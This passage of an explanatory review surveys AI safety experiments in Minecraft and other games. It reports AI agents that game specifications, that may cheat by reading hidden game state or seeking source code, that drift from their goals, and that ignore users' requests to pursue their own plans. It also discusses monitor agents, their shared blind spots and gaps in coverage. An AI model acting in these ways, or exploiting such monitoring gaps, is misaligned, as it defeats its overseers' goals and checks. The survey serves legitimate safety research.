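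An unexpected shortcut can reasonably count as another way to win if people only want to know whether the agent can do the task. But safety researchers use a test to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a shortcut that is harmless in a test may cause damage in a real company.

A more practical objection is that the money spent on checking logs might be better spent on more test runs. A log can run to a million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), and a strong model may have to read it several times while researchers refine their instructions. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the model judging the logs reads each one only a few times, whereas an agent has to process its growing history at every step. They add that looking for one particular behaviour in a text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is convincing for a well-defined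 question, such as whether the agent issued a refund, but less so for whether it did anything wrong, because the judge then needs a definition of wrong that covers things nobody expected.

### How Google DeepMind checked the dragon run

The four Argon agents had a goal that was easy to check in the server log, which records that one of the players earned "Free the End", the game's achievement for killing the dragon. Faldor and colleagues also kept every chat message and every program with its output, so they could examine how the agents behaved.

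Some of those checks were exact. Typed server commands can give a player items or move the player across the map, so they are an obvious way to cheat. The researchers disabled cheat commands and report that none of the agents' programs used a server command. The programs also could not write files or start other processes.

To catch less obvious kinds of cheating, the researchers relied partly on a fifth agent, the Observer, another copy of the same coding agent that also ran on Gemini 4 Argon but never played. It was told to check the players' claims against the record and report any fabricated results or specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. It could step in if a tool broke, but not to change the players' strategy. The Observer flagged no specification gaming, and the researchers found none in the sample of logs they read.

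This is better evidence than most game experiments provide, but the researchers had told the four agents not to exploit flaws in the game or the scoring. The clean result therefore suggests that the agents obeyed an instruction in one run, and it provides little evidence of what they would have done without it.

The Observer also runs on the same model as the players, so it may have the same blind spots. If Gemini 4 Argon tends to classify some trick as fair play, a second copy will probably do the same. Faldor and colleagues don't report how often the Observer misses real violations, or how large a sample of the logs they read. A simple test would be to plant a few violations in a run and count how many the Observer reports.

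The coverage also has a gap, because the players had web search outside the game. Faldor and colleagues report that none of the programs made a network request, and that no web source appears in the chat or the Observer's report. This rules out web access through the game programs, but it is weaker evidence about searches an agent might have made with its other tools.

The monitoring was fairly cheap. At introductory prices, the Observer cost at most about $290, the difference between the bill for the whole session and the players' bill up to the win. It probably cost less, since that difference also covers whatever the players did during the following day. Paying one person to watch the whole run would have cost about $545 at the $20 an hour that OpenAI paid its Minecraft freelancers. These figures leave out the time the researchers spent reading logs.

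### Was any of it cheating?

Two of the agents' tactics are hard to classify. One was using Mineflayer to read the dragon's internal state, including its current phase of behaviour, which a human player has to guess from how the dragon moves.

There is a good case that this was allowed. The researchers gave the agents Mineflayer, which normally supplies this information, so the agents didn't need to break into anything. Their instructions permitted any means "within the rules of survival mode", the ordinary mode of play. Faldor and colleagues openly list the extra information as a limitation of the result. But if the purpose was to find out whether agents can beat the game as a player does, access to hidden information partly defeats that purpose. In a contest against people, a tool that let one side see through solid rock would generally count as cheating.

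The other tactic was the mass jump into the void, which reset the stuck dragon by emptying the End. Faldor and colleagues point out that human players also jump into the void, as a shortcut back to their beds. The jump itself therefore looks like ordinary play, but emptying the End to reset the dragon is a different use that depends on how the server saves memory.

Whether this was "exploiting a flaw" depends on what counts as the flaw. A stuck dragon is arguably a fault in the game, and the agents removed it and went back to a working opponent. Their actions would be harder to defend if they had attacked the dragon while it was stuck, or reset it whenever a fight went badly.

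Researchers can answer nearly every factual question about both tactics from the logs, which record which program read the dragon's phase, who jumped, and when. But the logs can't show whether the tactics were allowed, because that depends on what the researchers meant by the rules of survival mode. If the rules allow anything the game and the supplied tools make possible, both tactics were fair. If players may use only what a person could see, reading the dragon's state was unfair and the jumps were fine. If the rules forbid exploiting unintended behavior in the software, the jumps are the doubtful tactic instead.

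A more precise rule would make some of this easy to check again. If the instructions had forbidden players to read the dragon's phase, a text search of the 2,783 programs would find most violations in seconds. The jumps into the void would be harder to check, because the server records the same kind of death whether a player jumps to get home or to reset the dragon. To tell them apart, a checker needs to know why the player jumped, and the main evidence for that is what the agents wrote to one another and in their notes.

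## What unintended behaviour has been found in these worlds?

The mass jump into the void was at worst a doubtful tactic, but other agents in game worlds have done things their designers plainly didn't want. One beat a villager to death. Another kept following a partner that made it lose points. A third stopped making diamond blocks and began a castle, and fifty agents told to build a civilization spent much of their time hiding in shelters. An agent may do such things because it misread the scene, learned the wrong goal, lost track of its work or got in its neighbours' way. The cause matters because a remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

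### A villager under the leaves

VPT starts almost every game by walking to the nearest tree and chopping it. *Interpretability in Action* describes an attempt to make it mistake something else for a tree. The researchers knew that vision models often recognise an object by something that merely tends to accompany it. A tree in Minecraft is a brown column with green leaves above it, and some of the game's computer-controlled villagers wear brown. So the researchers first looked for villagers standing under leaves. VPT sometimes attacked them, but they quickly ran away and it stopped.

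The researchers then put four invisible barrier blocks around one villager to keep it in place, and added leaves and logs above its head. There, VPT punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes. Killing a villager takes about 20 punches, so the deaths weren't caused by stray clicks.

The example is contrived, as the researchers say. In an ordinary game the villager would run away. The barriers also kept VPT at a distance, so it could never walk right up to its target as it would to a tree. The 30% rate comes from a scene designed to provoke an attack, so we can infer little from it about how many villagers VPT kills in normal play. But a contrived scene can still expose a shortcut that the policy uses all the time, such as treating anything brown under leaves as a tree, which works when only trees fit that description.

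VPT's choices are partly random, so it can behave differently in identical situations, but Minecraft let the researchers run the same scene repeatedly. With a villager under leaves at an equal distance on each side, VPT went left in about half of roughly 100 attempts and right in about half, but in several it ran past both villagers to some trees further away. In another test, the researchers gave it enough logs for a crafting table at the start of the game. On the first try, it picked up the logs, dropped them and went off to chop trees. The researchers ran more than 500 further episodes before they saw this again, so if they had stopped after one, they might have reported rare behaviour as typical.

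*Interpretability in Action* classes the killing as *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in an unfamiliar situation. But it also describes VPT as mistaking the villager for a tree. If that's right, VPT may have had the goal its trainers intended and misidentified its target. VPT's failure to chase the villagers who ran is weak evidence for this reading. An agent that had learned to attack villagers would have had a reason to follow them, but an agent with six seconds of memory may abandon any target that leaves the screen.

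The distinction is also less clear for a neural network than for a hunter. VPT may have no separate concept of a tree to be mistaken about. It may have learned only to hit brown columns under leaves, in which case the villager is a valid target. Experimenters can test this by changing one feature at a time, such as the clothes or the leaves, or by training VPT briefly on such scenes to see how easily it learns to leave villagers alone. Mistaken perception is the simpler explanation on the evidence so far.

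### A partner that leads the wrong way

*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), describes a better example of a mistaken goal, in an agent that had all the information it needed. The Cultural General Intelligence Team had trained this agent to learn by imitating others (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022).

Its tasks have the same parts as XLand's: a world, a game and some co-players. The agent moves around a bumpy plot, between 16 and 37 metres on a side, with obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a particular circular order, which changes from one episode to the next and which nobody tells it. The first sphere it enters earns +1. After that, each correct sphere earns +1 and each wrong one costs a point. Going round in the opposite direction also counts as correct, so with n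 spheres, a random guess at the order is right with probability

2 / (n − 1)!

which is 1 in 12 for five spheres.

In training, a bot that knows the correct order goes round the spheres at first, then disappears. The agent does best if it follows the bot, remembers the route and repeats it alone. With this training, the agent usually got the order right on its first try.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. Suppose the right order is A, B, C, D, E and the anti-expert goes A, C, E, B, D. An agent that follows it earns one point for A and loses one for each of the next four spheres, so it has −3 points after one circuit and loses five more on each further circuit. In the experiment, the agent followed the anti-expert and its score kept falling. It would usually have scored 0 or 1 by standing still or moving at random.

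Unlike the first XLand agent, this agent receives its past reward as an input, so it could have noticed the penalties and started trying other orders. It also had no trouble getting around the obstacles. Shah and colleagues contrast this with incompetence, which they saw when they turned the agent's observations upside down and it got stuck in one spot, doing nothing coherent. They use the term goal misgeneralization only when an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but its goal does not. The agent must also be capable of the intended task in that situation, meaning that a little extra training would be enough to teach it.

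The imitation case fits this definition better than the villager does, but it's easy to read too much into the negative reward. The network's weights stayed fixed during the test, so the penalties didn't train the agent to stop. The agent could use them only as information, and it had little practice in doing so when they conflicted with a partner's example, because the experts it trained beside knew the right order. During training, following the expert had earned the same reward as visiting the spheres correctly. The designers had also steered the agent's attention towards its partner by training the network to predict where the partner was. Shah and colleagues are right that nobody rewarded the agent specifically for following, but this prediction task may have made following an easy rule to learn.

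The Cultural General Intelligence Team built the agent for a different purpose, so nobody had designed it to fail in this way. That makes the case more convincing than a staged demonstration, though it covers only one kind of agent in one family of tasks. The test was simple to run in this world because the researchers could swap the partner, keep everything else the same and read off the exact score.

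Another of their experiments, in a flat grid, suggests what causes such errors. An agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields for protection. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around. In tests of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, which left less time for apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included situations with no monsters, did almost as well as one trained on the full 200. By analogy, some training with unreliable partners might well have prevented the imitating agent's error, but its designers would have had to think of including them.

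### Diamonds, ore, gold and a castle

VPT and the imitating agent got their goals from training, so people have to infer those goals from their behaviour. Andrzejewski instead wrote his agent's goal in a prompt, which told a language model that it was "an all-powerful god named 'Diamond Maximizer'" and that it should fill a bounded part of a Minecraft world with diamonds. The area was about 100 by 100 blocks and 320 high, or 3.2 million blocks in total. The agent acted by typing server commands, and a single fill command can change at most 32,768 blocks, so the job needs at least about 100 commands.

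In the early runs, the agent affected places outside the boundary. It spawned chests full of diamonds, put diamonds on creatures and at one point crashed the game. Some Minecraft commands apply to every creature in the world, wherever it is. These are harder to check against a boundary set in coordinates, because they name no coordinates themselves. Neither the agent nor the model that later monitored it detected this problem at first. Andrzejewski responded by telling the agent to use only the fill command, which it then did.

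With the new prompt, the agent made only diamond blocks for its first five to ten actions. Around action 14 it began placing diamond ore, and at action 22 it filled an area with gold ore. Over the next 20 actions it built something like a castle from gold, glass and end stone. Andrzejewski calls this *goal drift*, a gradual departure from the assigned goal over many actions. When the drift began is debatable, because the prompt asked for "diamonds" and diamond ore contains them, but the use of gold is a clear departure.

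The most obvious possible cause of the drift is the agent's limited memory. At each step, the model received its instructions, its last ten actions and the word "Continue". It therefore lost the record of its earlier work, including which parts of the area it had already filled, and it had no screenshots to replace that record. The goal always stayed at the top of the input, so the agent can't have drifted because the goal was missing.

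Andrzejewski has a different explanation. A language model picks each word partly at random, so it occasionally writes "diamond_ore" where it would normally write "diamond_block". That mistake is then among the last ten actions, and the model continues the pattern and makes further mistakes.

This probably describes how the drift spread, but it doesn't explain well why the drift started when it did. If every action carried the same 1-in-14 chance of a first slip, the slip would come within five actions in about 31% of runs and after the 30th in about 11%. Andrzejewski reports that it came at roughly the same action in several trials. That fits better with a cause that takes effect at a certain point, such as the memory window, which starts dropping actions at about the 11th. He reports no runs with a longer or shorter window, which would be the natural test.

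His solution was a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no memory of its own. It periodically checked what the agent had been doing and restated the goal if the agent had strayed. The agent completed the task in none of five attempts in the initial runs and in all five in the final runs.

Five runs in each group is a very small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Five successes can be distributed among ten runs in 252 ways, and only one puts them all in the final group. The repaired agent's reliability is much less certain, since an agent that succeeds 70% of the time would still have about a 17% chance of five successes in a row. Andrzejewski had also revised the prompt between runs, so the second model may not account for all of the improvement. His assessments of that model conflict too. He writes that it "completely eliminated the goal drift issues", but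 also that it struggled to recognise subtle drift.

If the second model did make the difference, it did so by repeating a goal the agent already had. A reminder next to the latest actions may influence the agent more than an instruction far above them, or the reminder may help because it arrives just when something has gone wrong. Runs with a fixed reminder every few actions, whether or not the agent had strayed, would separate these explanations.

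The outcome was easy to check in Minecraft, where a program can count the diamond blocks inside the boundary and list every change outside it. Stopping the agent was harder, because it issued commands faster than the people playing alongside it could react.

Later agents have run for far longer. *CivBench* (2026) tests language-model agents in the strategy game Civilization VI, where a single game lasts more than 300 turns and takes thousands of tool calls. The agents had 76 tools for reading and playing the game, but they consistently checked the game's state too rarely and failed to follow through on commitments. This only partly resembles goal drift, because an agent can neglect a plan without adopting another goal. The Argon team was still trying to kill the dragon after 27 hours, so a long run of actions doesn't always lead to drift. Its agents kept written notes, used a much newer model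 and had a goal with a definite end, and we can't tell from the comparison which of these differences mattered.

### Project Sid and the work of the scaffold

Groups of agents can fail in ways that a single agent can't. In *Project Sid* (2024), a company then called Altera set out to build societies of agents in Minecraft. It argued that the ultimate benchmark for AI agents is the ability to live and make progress within a civilization. The largest simulations put a thousand agents in one world, according to BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*.

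Drawing on the BBC's article, Üren (2025) reports in *Bin yapay zeka kendi köyünü kurdu* that the agents farmed, traded in emeralds and took on roles such as leader and priest, and that some offered bribes for influence. Üren also describes them as worrying about missing group members and lighting the way home for them.

The failures are more useful for safety. Some groups of agents got caught in endless loops of politeness, and others kept pursuing goals they couldn't reach. The company had to add mechanisms to break these loops and keep the society from collapsing. When it opened its servers to the public, users complained that the agents were too independent. The agents didn't always do what people asked, and carried on with their own long-term plans.

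One criticism of the project is that press reports greatly exaggerated what its agents could do. On this view, much of the skill came from the *scaffold*, the software that turns a language model's output into actions and selects what the model reads. The agents chose very high-level actions, such as whole tasks, and the scaffold carried them out. The agents looked far less capable in the video footage than in the press reports.

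The loop-breaking mechanisms strengthen this objection. If a society survives because its builders interrupt it whenever it stalls, its survival is evidence about the builders' design at least as much as about the language model. The politeness loops are better evidence about the model because nobody designed them, but the accounts of them give no rate. The Minecraft server can record every emerald transferred, but someone has to interpret the conversation to decide whether a payment was a bribe or an agent was a priest.

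### Fifty agents and the first night

*Agents in Games* (Y Combinator, 2026) has a simpler scaffold and a better record. It describes experiments that Y Combinator, a start-up investor, ran with Olam Labs, which builds test worlds for groups of agents. The software for the experiments draws on Mineflayer and Mindcraft. Mindcraft, which White, Nottingham and colleagues presented in *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025), is a platform for studying how language-model agents work together in Minecraft.

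Fifty copies of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in a survival world with the goal "Build a thriving civilization." They had no assigned roles, but they could message one another, look up names in a directory and keep files on a shared machine.

Fifty agents cut down almost every tree in reach within 90 seconds. Each had a good reason to gather wood, but together they left the settlement short of it. An agent called Ada wrote the settlement's first plan, which already asked everyone to replant saplings and look further afield. Her name was first in the directory, and 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first direct message to her, according to Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen*. She received 616 direct messages in all and became the leader without a vote.

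When night fell, monsters came out. The run had 34 deaths, 22 of them before minute 20. Agents that died came back straight away and lost only what they were carrying, but the group still became much more cautious. The agents gave up many of their early projects and crowded into shelters on later nights. After the third night, Ada told them to "Idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks".

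When food ran short, the agents set up procedures for managing it. One of them, Ines, kept a list of who was hungry and approved withdrawals from the chests, even for a single cooked cod. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one wheat plant. Bram wrote to eleven other agents asking for string to make a fishing rod, then killed a spider to get it himself. By the time he had made the rod, he was too hungry to walk to the water, so he gave the rod away.

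The agents made one rule after Ada threw a cooked chicken to Noor, who was hungry, and Esme picked it up and ate it. They reviewed the incident without blaming anyone and decided that rations must go into chests with the recipient's name on them. Berliner Zeitung reports that the English word for throwing appeared in 7 messages before the incident and 125 after it, 85 of them warnings.

Like many of the others, the rule was a sensible response to a real problem, but together the rules took up time that hungry agents needed to find food. The fifty agents sent about 5,900 messages, or one per agent every minute and a half.

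### What one run of the colony can show

Berliner Zeitung points out that this was a single run with a single model. The run proves nothing about agents in general, but it does show that such a retreat can happen, and the server's records make that hard to dispute. They include the time of each death, the average food level and the number of actions the agents took in every five minutes. Researchers can also compare the agents' beliefs with the facts. Ines's list came with a warning that its figures were reports and not live values, but the game stored every player's exact hunger.

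The cause of the retreat is harder to establish. Y Combinator attributes the agents' caution to the first night's deaths, and the order of events supports this. There were only 12 deaths in the 160 minutes after minute 20, about a fifteenth of the earlier rate, as one would expect if caution worked. But wood was scarce by then, food was running low, and the agents had a leader whose instructions reached everyone. Any of these could have kept them indoors. Rerunning the same world without monsters would test the explanation directly.

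The 46 first messages to Ada are weaker evidence than 46 independent observations would be, because all of the agents were copies of one model reading the same list. A tendency to write to the first name would show up in nearly all of them. If researchers shuffled the directory for each agent and a single leader still emerged, they would know that the colony's hierarchy didn't depend on alphabetical order or some similar accident.

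The agents' caution was a mistake here because dying did them little harm and hiding set them back much more. They had evidence of this each time one of them came back to life. But the mistake was not obvious, since avoiding death is a good policy in most settings and their instructions said nothing about taking risks.

### Contests between teams

The same project set teams of GPT-6.1 Sol agents against teams running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. With ten agents per team, the GPT side won six of nine games of Bed Wars, a Minecraft contest in which each side tries to destroy the other's base. With fifty agents per team, it won six of seven games of Mindustry, a separate game of factory building and combat, according to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*.

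These are small numbers. If two teams were equally good, one of them would win at least six games out of nine about half the time, so the Bed Wars score is no evidence of a difference. One of them would win 6–1 or better about one time in eight.

Xataka's *Pusieron a unos agentes de IA a jugar al Minecraft* reports that the team of Claude agents defended more and wrote more formal messages, while the team of GPT agents used clipped commands and wrote scripts to take the enemy's defences apart. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* quotes the researchers on a bug that stopped the agents' tool from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed the bug and shared workarounds, but several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible.

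ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026) makes a more serious claim, that the GPT teams looked for the games' source code to gain an advantage and the Claude teams did not. The piece is a short summary of a ZDNet article, so the claim needs better support. Whether this was cheating depends on what the agents' instructions allowed, as with the Argon team's tactics.

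### Errors of perception, goal, memory and coordination

Most of these cases have one likely cause and at least one plausible rival:

| Case | Most likely error | Rival explanation | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT kills the villager | Perception: it takes the villager for a tree | Goal: it has learned to hit anything brown under leaves | Change the clothes and leaves one at a time, then train briefly on such scenes |
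| The agent follows the anti-expert | Goal: it has learned to follow its partner | Attention: its training fixed on the partner at the expense of the penalties | Train without the exercise of predicting the partner's position |
| The diamond agent builds a castle | Memory: it loses the record of its earlier work | Chance: one odd word sets a pattern that it continues | Vary the length of the memory window |
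| Project Sid's agents get stuck in politeness | Coordination: each reply calls for another | Scaffold: the software keeps prompting the agents to answer | Run the same agents with a different scaffold |
| The colony hides and goes hungry | Coordination: approvals and shelters crowd out finding food | Goal: each agent puts its own survival above the colony's success | Turn off the monsters, or tell the agents that death costs little |

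One error can also lead to others. If an agent in the colony misperceives a full chest as empty and its report goes into Ines's list, all fifty agents may plan around the mistake. Game worlds are well suited to tracing such chains because the server still stores the chest's true contents.

The Claude agents that gave up on breaking blocks drew the wrong conclusion from a tool that didn't work. Their failure doesn't fit any of the four categories well, because they noticed that the blocks weren't breaking, and nothing suggests that they had forgotten their goal or were at odds with their team.

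## Which alignment methods have been tried in Minecraft?

Andrzejewski's diamond agent stayed on task once a second model kept restating its goal, but that goal was easy to state. People often want things they can recognise but can't define, such as a house that suits the village around it. Researchers have tried to teach Minecraft agents such goals by giving them examples, by giving them judgements, and by having them infer what a player is building. One group also set out to study whether agents accept being corrected or switched off.

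### BASALT: four tasks with no reward

BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, was a competition that ran in 2021 and 2022. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, chose four tasks for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write:

- find a cave;
- make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it;
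- build a pen beside a village house and lead a pair of animals into it;
- build a house in the style of the village without damaging anything.

The teams received a short description of each task and recordings of people doing it. Where a task called for a picture, the agent's view when it ended the episode counted as the picture, because Minecraft has no camera.

Teams in BASALT could use almost any method, including writing a reward themselves. The organizers deliberately barred them from taking extra information from the simulator, because real tasks don't usually come with a perfect simulator. Teams therefore had to work without the exact record that attracts other safety researchers to games.

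People judged the results by watching videos of two agents attempting the same task and choosing the better one. The TrueSkill rating system turned these choices into scores. The organisers expected the judging to cost about $100 per submission. Rohin Shah, the lead organiser, explains that they didn't automate the judging because anyone with an automatic test of success could use it as a reward function, and the tasks were meant to be ones for which nobody has such a function.

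### Why the designers wanted an open world

Shah argues that a method for learning what people want needs a setting where the agent could have pursued many other goals. In the video game Pong, an agent either hits the ball back or loses, so the goal is largely clear from the game. Agents driven only by curiosity get high scores in many Atari games without receiving a reward. In Hopper, a test with a simulated one-legged robot, an agent trained on a constant reward earns about a third of an expert's score, mostly for not falling over.

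An agent can infer much less about the intended goal from Minecraft itself. The organisers trained an example agent by behavioural cloning on the recordings, and it learned to walk up to waterfalls but rarely made one. Shah, Wild and colleagues suspect this is because pouring water is a tiny fraction of what people do in the recordings. The agent had learned something close to the intended goal, and the difference was visible because Minecraft is open-ended enough to allow both behaviours.

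Shah adds that researchers who test feedback methods in Atari can adjust their settings until the game's true score goes up. Nobody has such a score for a real task, so these tests probably make the methods look better than they are.

This is a good argument for choosing Minecraft, but the competition's rules weakened it. Teams knew all four tasks in advance and trained a separate agent for each, so programmers could write their own knowledge of a task, such as what a waterfall is, into the agent.

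### How the entries compared with people

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks in 2021. Three did much better than the rest, and their scores were so close that another round of judging might have changed their order (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*). Three others scored below the behavioural-cloning baseline.

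The winner, KAIROS, navigated with a policy that imitated people and used scripts for much of the rest. The scripts relied on an image classifier, trained on about 82,000 labelled pictures, to detect when the agent was facing a cave or a mountain. The runner-up, obsidian, used only imitation. Its network had a memory, which helped the agent stay beside a new waterfall to take the picture instead of wandering off.

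In 2022, the organisers gave teams VPT to build on, so every agent could already get around the world. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these average scores:

| Entry | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first) | Scripts, image recognition and VPT | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | Copying actions from the most similar recorded moment | 0.13 |
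| voggite (third) | An improved version of behavioural cloning | 0.06 |
| Baseline | VPT with behavioural cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and a learned reward | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation, then a learned reward | −0.38 |
| Random actions | | −1.35 |

The scores only compare agents with others in the same competition, so they can't show progress from one year to the next. But the gap between people and the best agent is more than twice the gap between the best and second-best agents.

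GoUp's lead came mostly from the waterfall and house tasks. For the house, its programmers wrote fixed routines for building pillars, walls and doors. It scored 1.11 on that task, while no other team scored above 0.04. GoUp did well because people had already worked out what a house needs, so its score is little help in understanding how an agent could learn what people want.

The judges also answered more specific questions. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) published their answers with the videos and 3,049 comparisons. GoUp made waterfalls almost as often as people did, but it was worse at choosing a good location and taking a good picture, which a count of waterfalls would not have shown.

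Some of the questions were about harm. The instructions prohibited damaging houses, taking animals from existing pens and attacking villagers. Milani and colleagues expect an agent that acts at random to score well on the harm questions and badly on everything else, so a good score on them isn't evidence that an agent has learned to avoid harm.

### Why reward learning didn't win

BASALT's organisers hoped to encourage methods that learn a reward from people's judgements. In the usual version, a person compares two clips, A and B, and a network learns to give each clip a reward R so that

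P(A is preferred) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A's reward is 2 points higher than B's, the network predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning on these rewards.

NotYourRL, which finished third in 2021, tried to learn a reward from human comparisons of clips but ran out of time to collect them, so it generated the comparisons with a program. The program always ranked a person's clip above the agent's, the agent's above one with random actions, and a later clip above an earlier one. The learned reward matched these rankings more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. But training on it didn't visibly improve the agent, and the team submitted a version trained only by imitation.

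Shah, Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels contained too little information about the task. For example, a network could predict most of them from how smoothly people move the camera, without learning anything about waterfalls. Predicting preferences accurately is therefore weak evidence that a reward captures what people want. None of the top three teams that year used live human feedback during training.

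In 2022, KAIROS and KABasalt made more serious attempts, and both finished very slightly below plain imitation. Both had limited computing power and human feedback. The organisers retrained finalists' agents on a single graphics processor for up to four days, with at most ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks. The judges in BEDD took about 5.4 minutes per comparison, including the time to write their reasons. At that rate, ten hours would yield about 110 comparisons, although judging short clips without written reasons would be faster. VPT's reinforcement learning had used far more computing power, and its reward was already written.

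In the competition, scripts and imitation beat reward learning on a small budget, but this might not hold on a larger one. The organisers' advisers gave research prizes to both reward-learning teams despite their low scores.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of outputs, is now a standard way to train language-model assistants, but it became standard through work outside Minecraft. The 2021 BASALT proposal cites a language model that had learned to write summaries from human comparisons. BASALT was an attempt to bring the same approach to agents that act over thousands of steps.

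### Trying to give VPT a new goal

Hand-written rewards can also fail, even when the agent starts with useful skills. One small project retrained VPT to explore and survive, with points for reaching new territory and a large penalty for dying. The agent reportedly learned to avoid monsters and dangerous falls, but without published survival rates, it is unclear how much it improved.

The same project then rewarded VPT in stages for gathering the materials for an iron sword. The agent either kept behaving as before or wandered at random. The researchers took this as a sign that VPT was pursuing an internal goal left over from its earlier training. A simpler explanation is that it rarely came across the rewarded actions, since it was training in only ten copies of the game at a time. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it is poor evidence of such a goal.

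### An assistant that has to infer the goal

In BASALT, people told the agent what to do and judged it afterwards. An *assistance game* puts the person inside the task instead. A human and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the goal, θ. Their policies together should maximise

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

Here E is the average over possible games, sₜ is the state of the world, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The assistant must infer θ from the human's actions.

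*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents assistance games as a possible replacement for RLHF. An assistant trained on a person's approval can benefit from fooling that person. In an assistance game, fooling the person earns no reward unless it also serves their real goal. The assistant also has a reason to ask or wait when it isn't sure what the person wants.

In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, an assistant helps a human build a house from a blueprint that only the human can see. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. The blueprints come from houses that people built in another study, so they have recognisable walls and roofs, and an assistant can guess a lot about a house from the first few blocks.

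If d is the number of blocks someone still has to place or break to finish the house, an action that changes the world from s to s′ earns

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Suppose the assistant thinks a block belongs in a certain place with probability p. Placing it there earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so the assistant should place the block only if p is more than one half. Otherwise it does better to do something else, such as digging the foundations, and wait for the human to reveal more of the plan.

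### Guessing first, then planning

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. An untrained assistant places most blocks incorrectly, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best version built only about 7% of the house.

To make learning easier, some of these attempts rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. According to the paper, this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks instead. This small change can therefore remove the shared goal that was supposed to make the assistant safe.

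Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, which plans by searching through a tree of possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and how to score a win, but an assistant knows neither the goal nor what the human will do next. AssistanceZero's network therefore makes two extra predictions: how likely each type of block is at each position, and the human's next action. The search tries out sequences of actions and estimates the reward of each step by averaging over the possible goals:

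R̂ = Σ_θ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) · p(θ | what has happened so far)

In tests with a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. Once trained, its network did equally well without the search.

The simulated human used in training matters as much as the algorithm, because an assistant trained with an unrealistic partner may misread real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. Simulated humans that only tried to earn the most reward built much faster than these people and predicted their actions badly. The best simulated humans combined imitation with planning, and one of them finished 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people.

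### Comparison with imitation, and 16 human players

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two kinds of imitation, using this better simulated human:

| Assistant's training | Human's actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 245 | |
| Predicting a builder's next action, as code autocomplete does | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then imitating a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
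| Assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

The table has no row for RLHF because over half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a human judge would struggle to say whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used only the imitation stage that normally comes before RLHF. The assistant they trained this way had recordings of a human helper from nine sessions, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation with an exact reward. The result is good evidence against imitation from a few examples, but it doesn't show that assistance games are better than RLHF.

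Sixteen people then each built the same house in Minecraft four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant, and with an expert human assistant. They did a practice round first, and the order of the conditions varied. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

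Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to correction. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others, because the correction was evidence about the blueprint. An assistant already certain of the blueprint would have no reason to do this and might treat the broken block as the player's mistake. The game had no off switch and gave the assistant little opportunity to deceive anyone, so Laidlaw and colleagues' argument about deception remains untested.

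### From houses to conversations

The method needs a goal that the computer can score during training, which in the building game is a blueprint stored in memory. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a similar setup for language models, in which one model plays a user with a hidden task, the assistant talks to it, and another model judges whether the task got done. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests, which would give the assistant an incentive to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed.

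Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, write that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. One obstacle is that the standard theory assumes one fixed goal from a known list, but people change their minds. Someone who asks for cake ingredients may later specify a vanilla cake for 12 and then rule out dairy. The paper's system, GOOD, uses a language model to keep a list of possible goals in plain words, drop the unlikely ones and rank the rest. The agent acts on the likely goals and can ask about the others.

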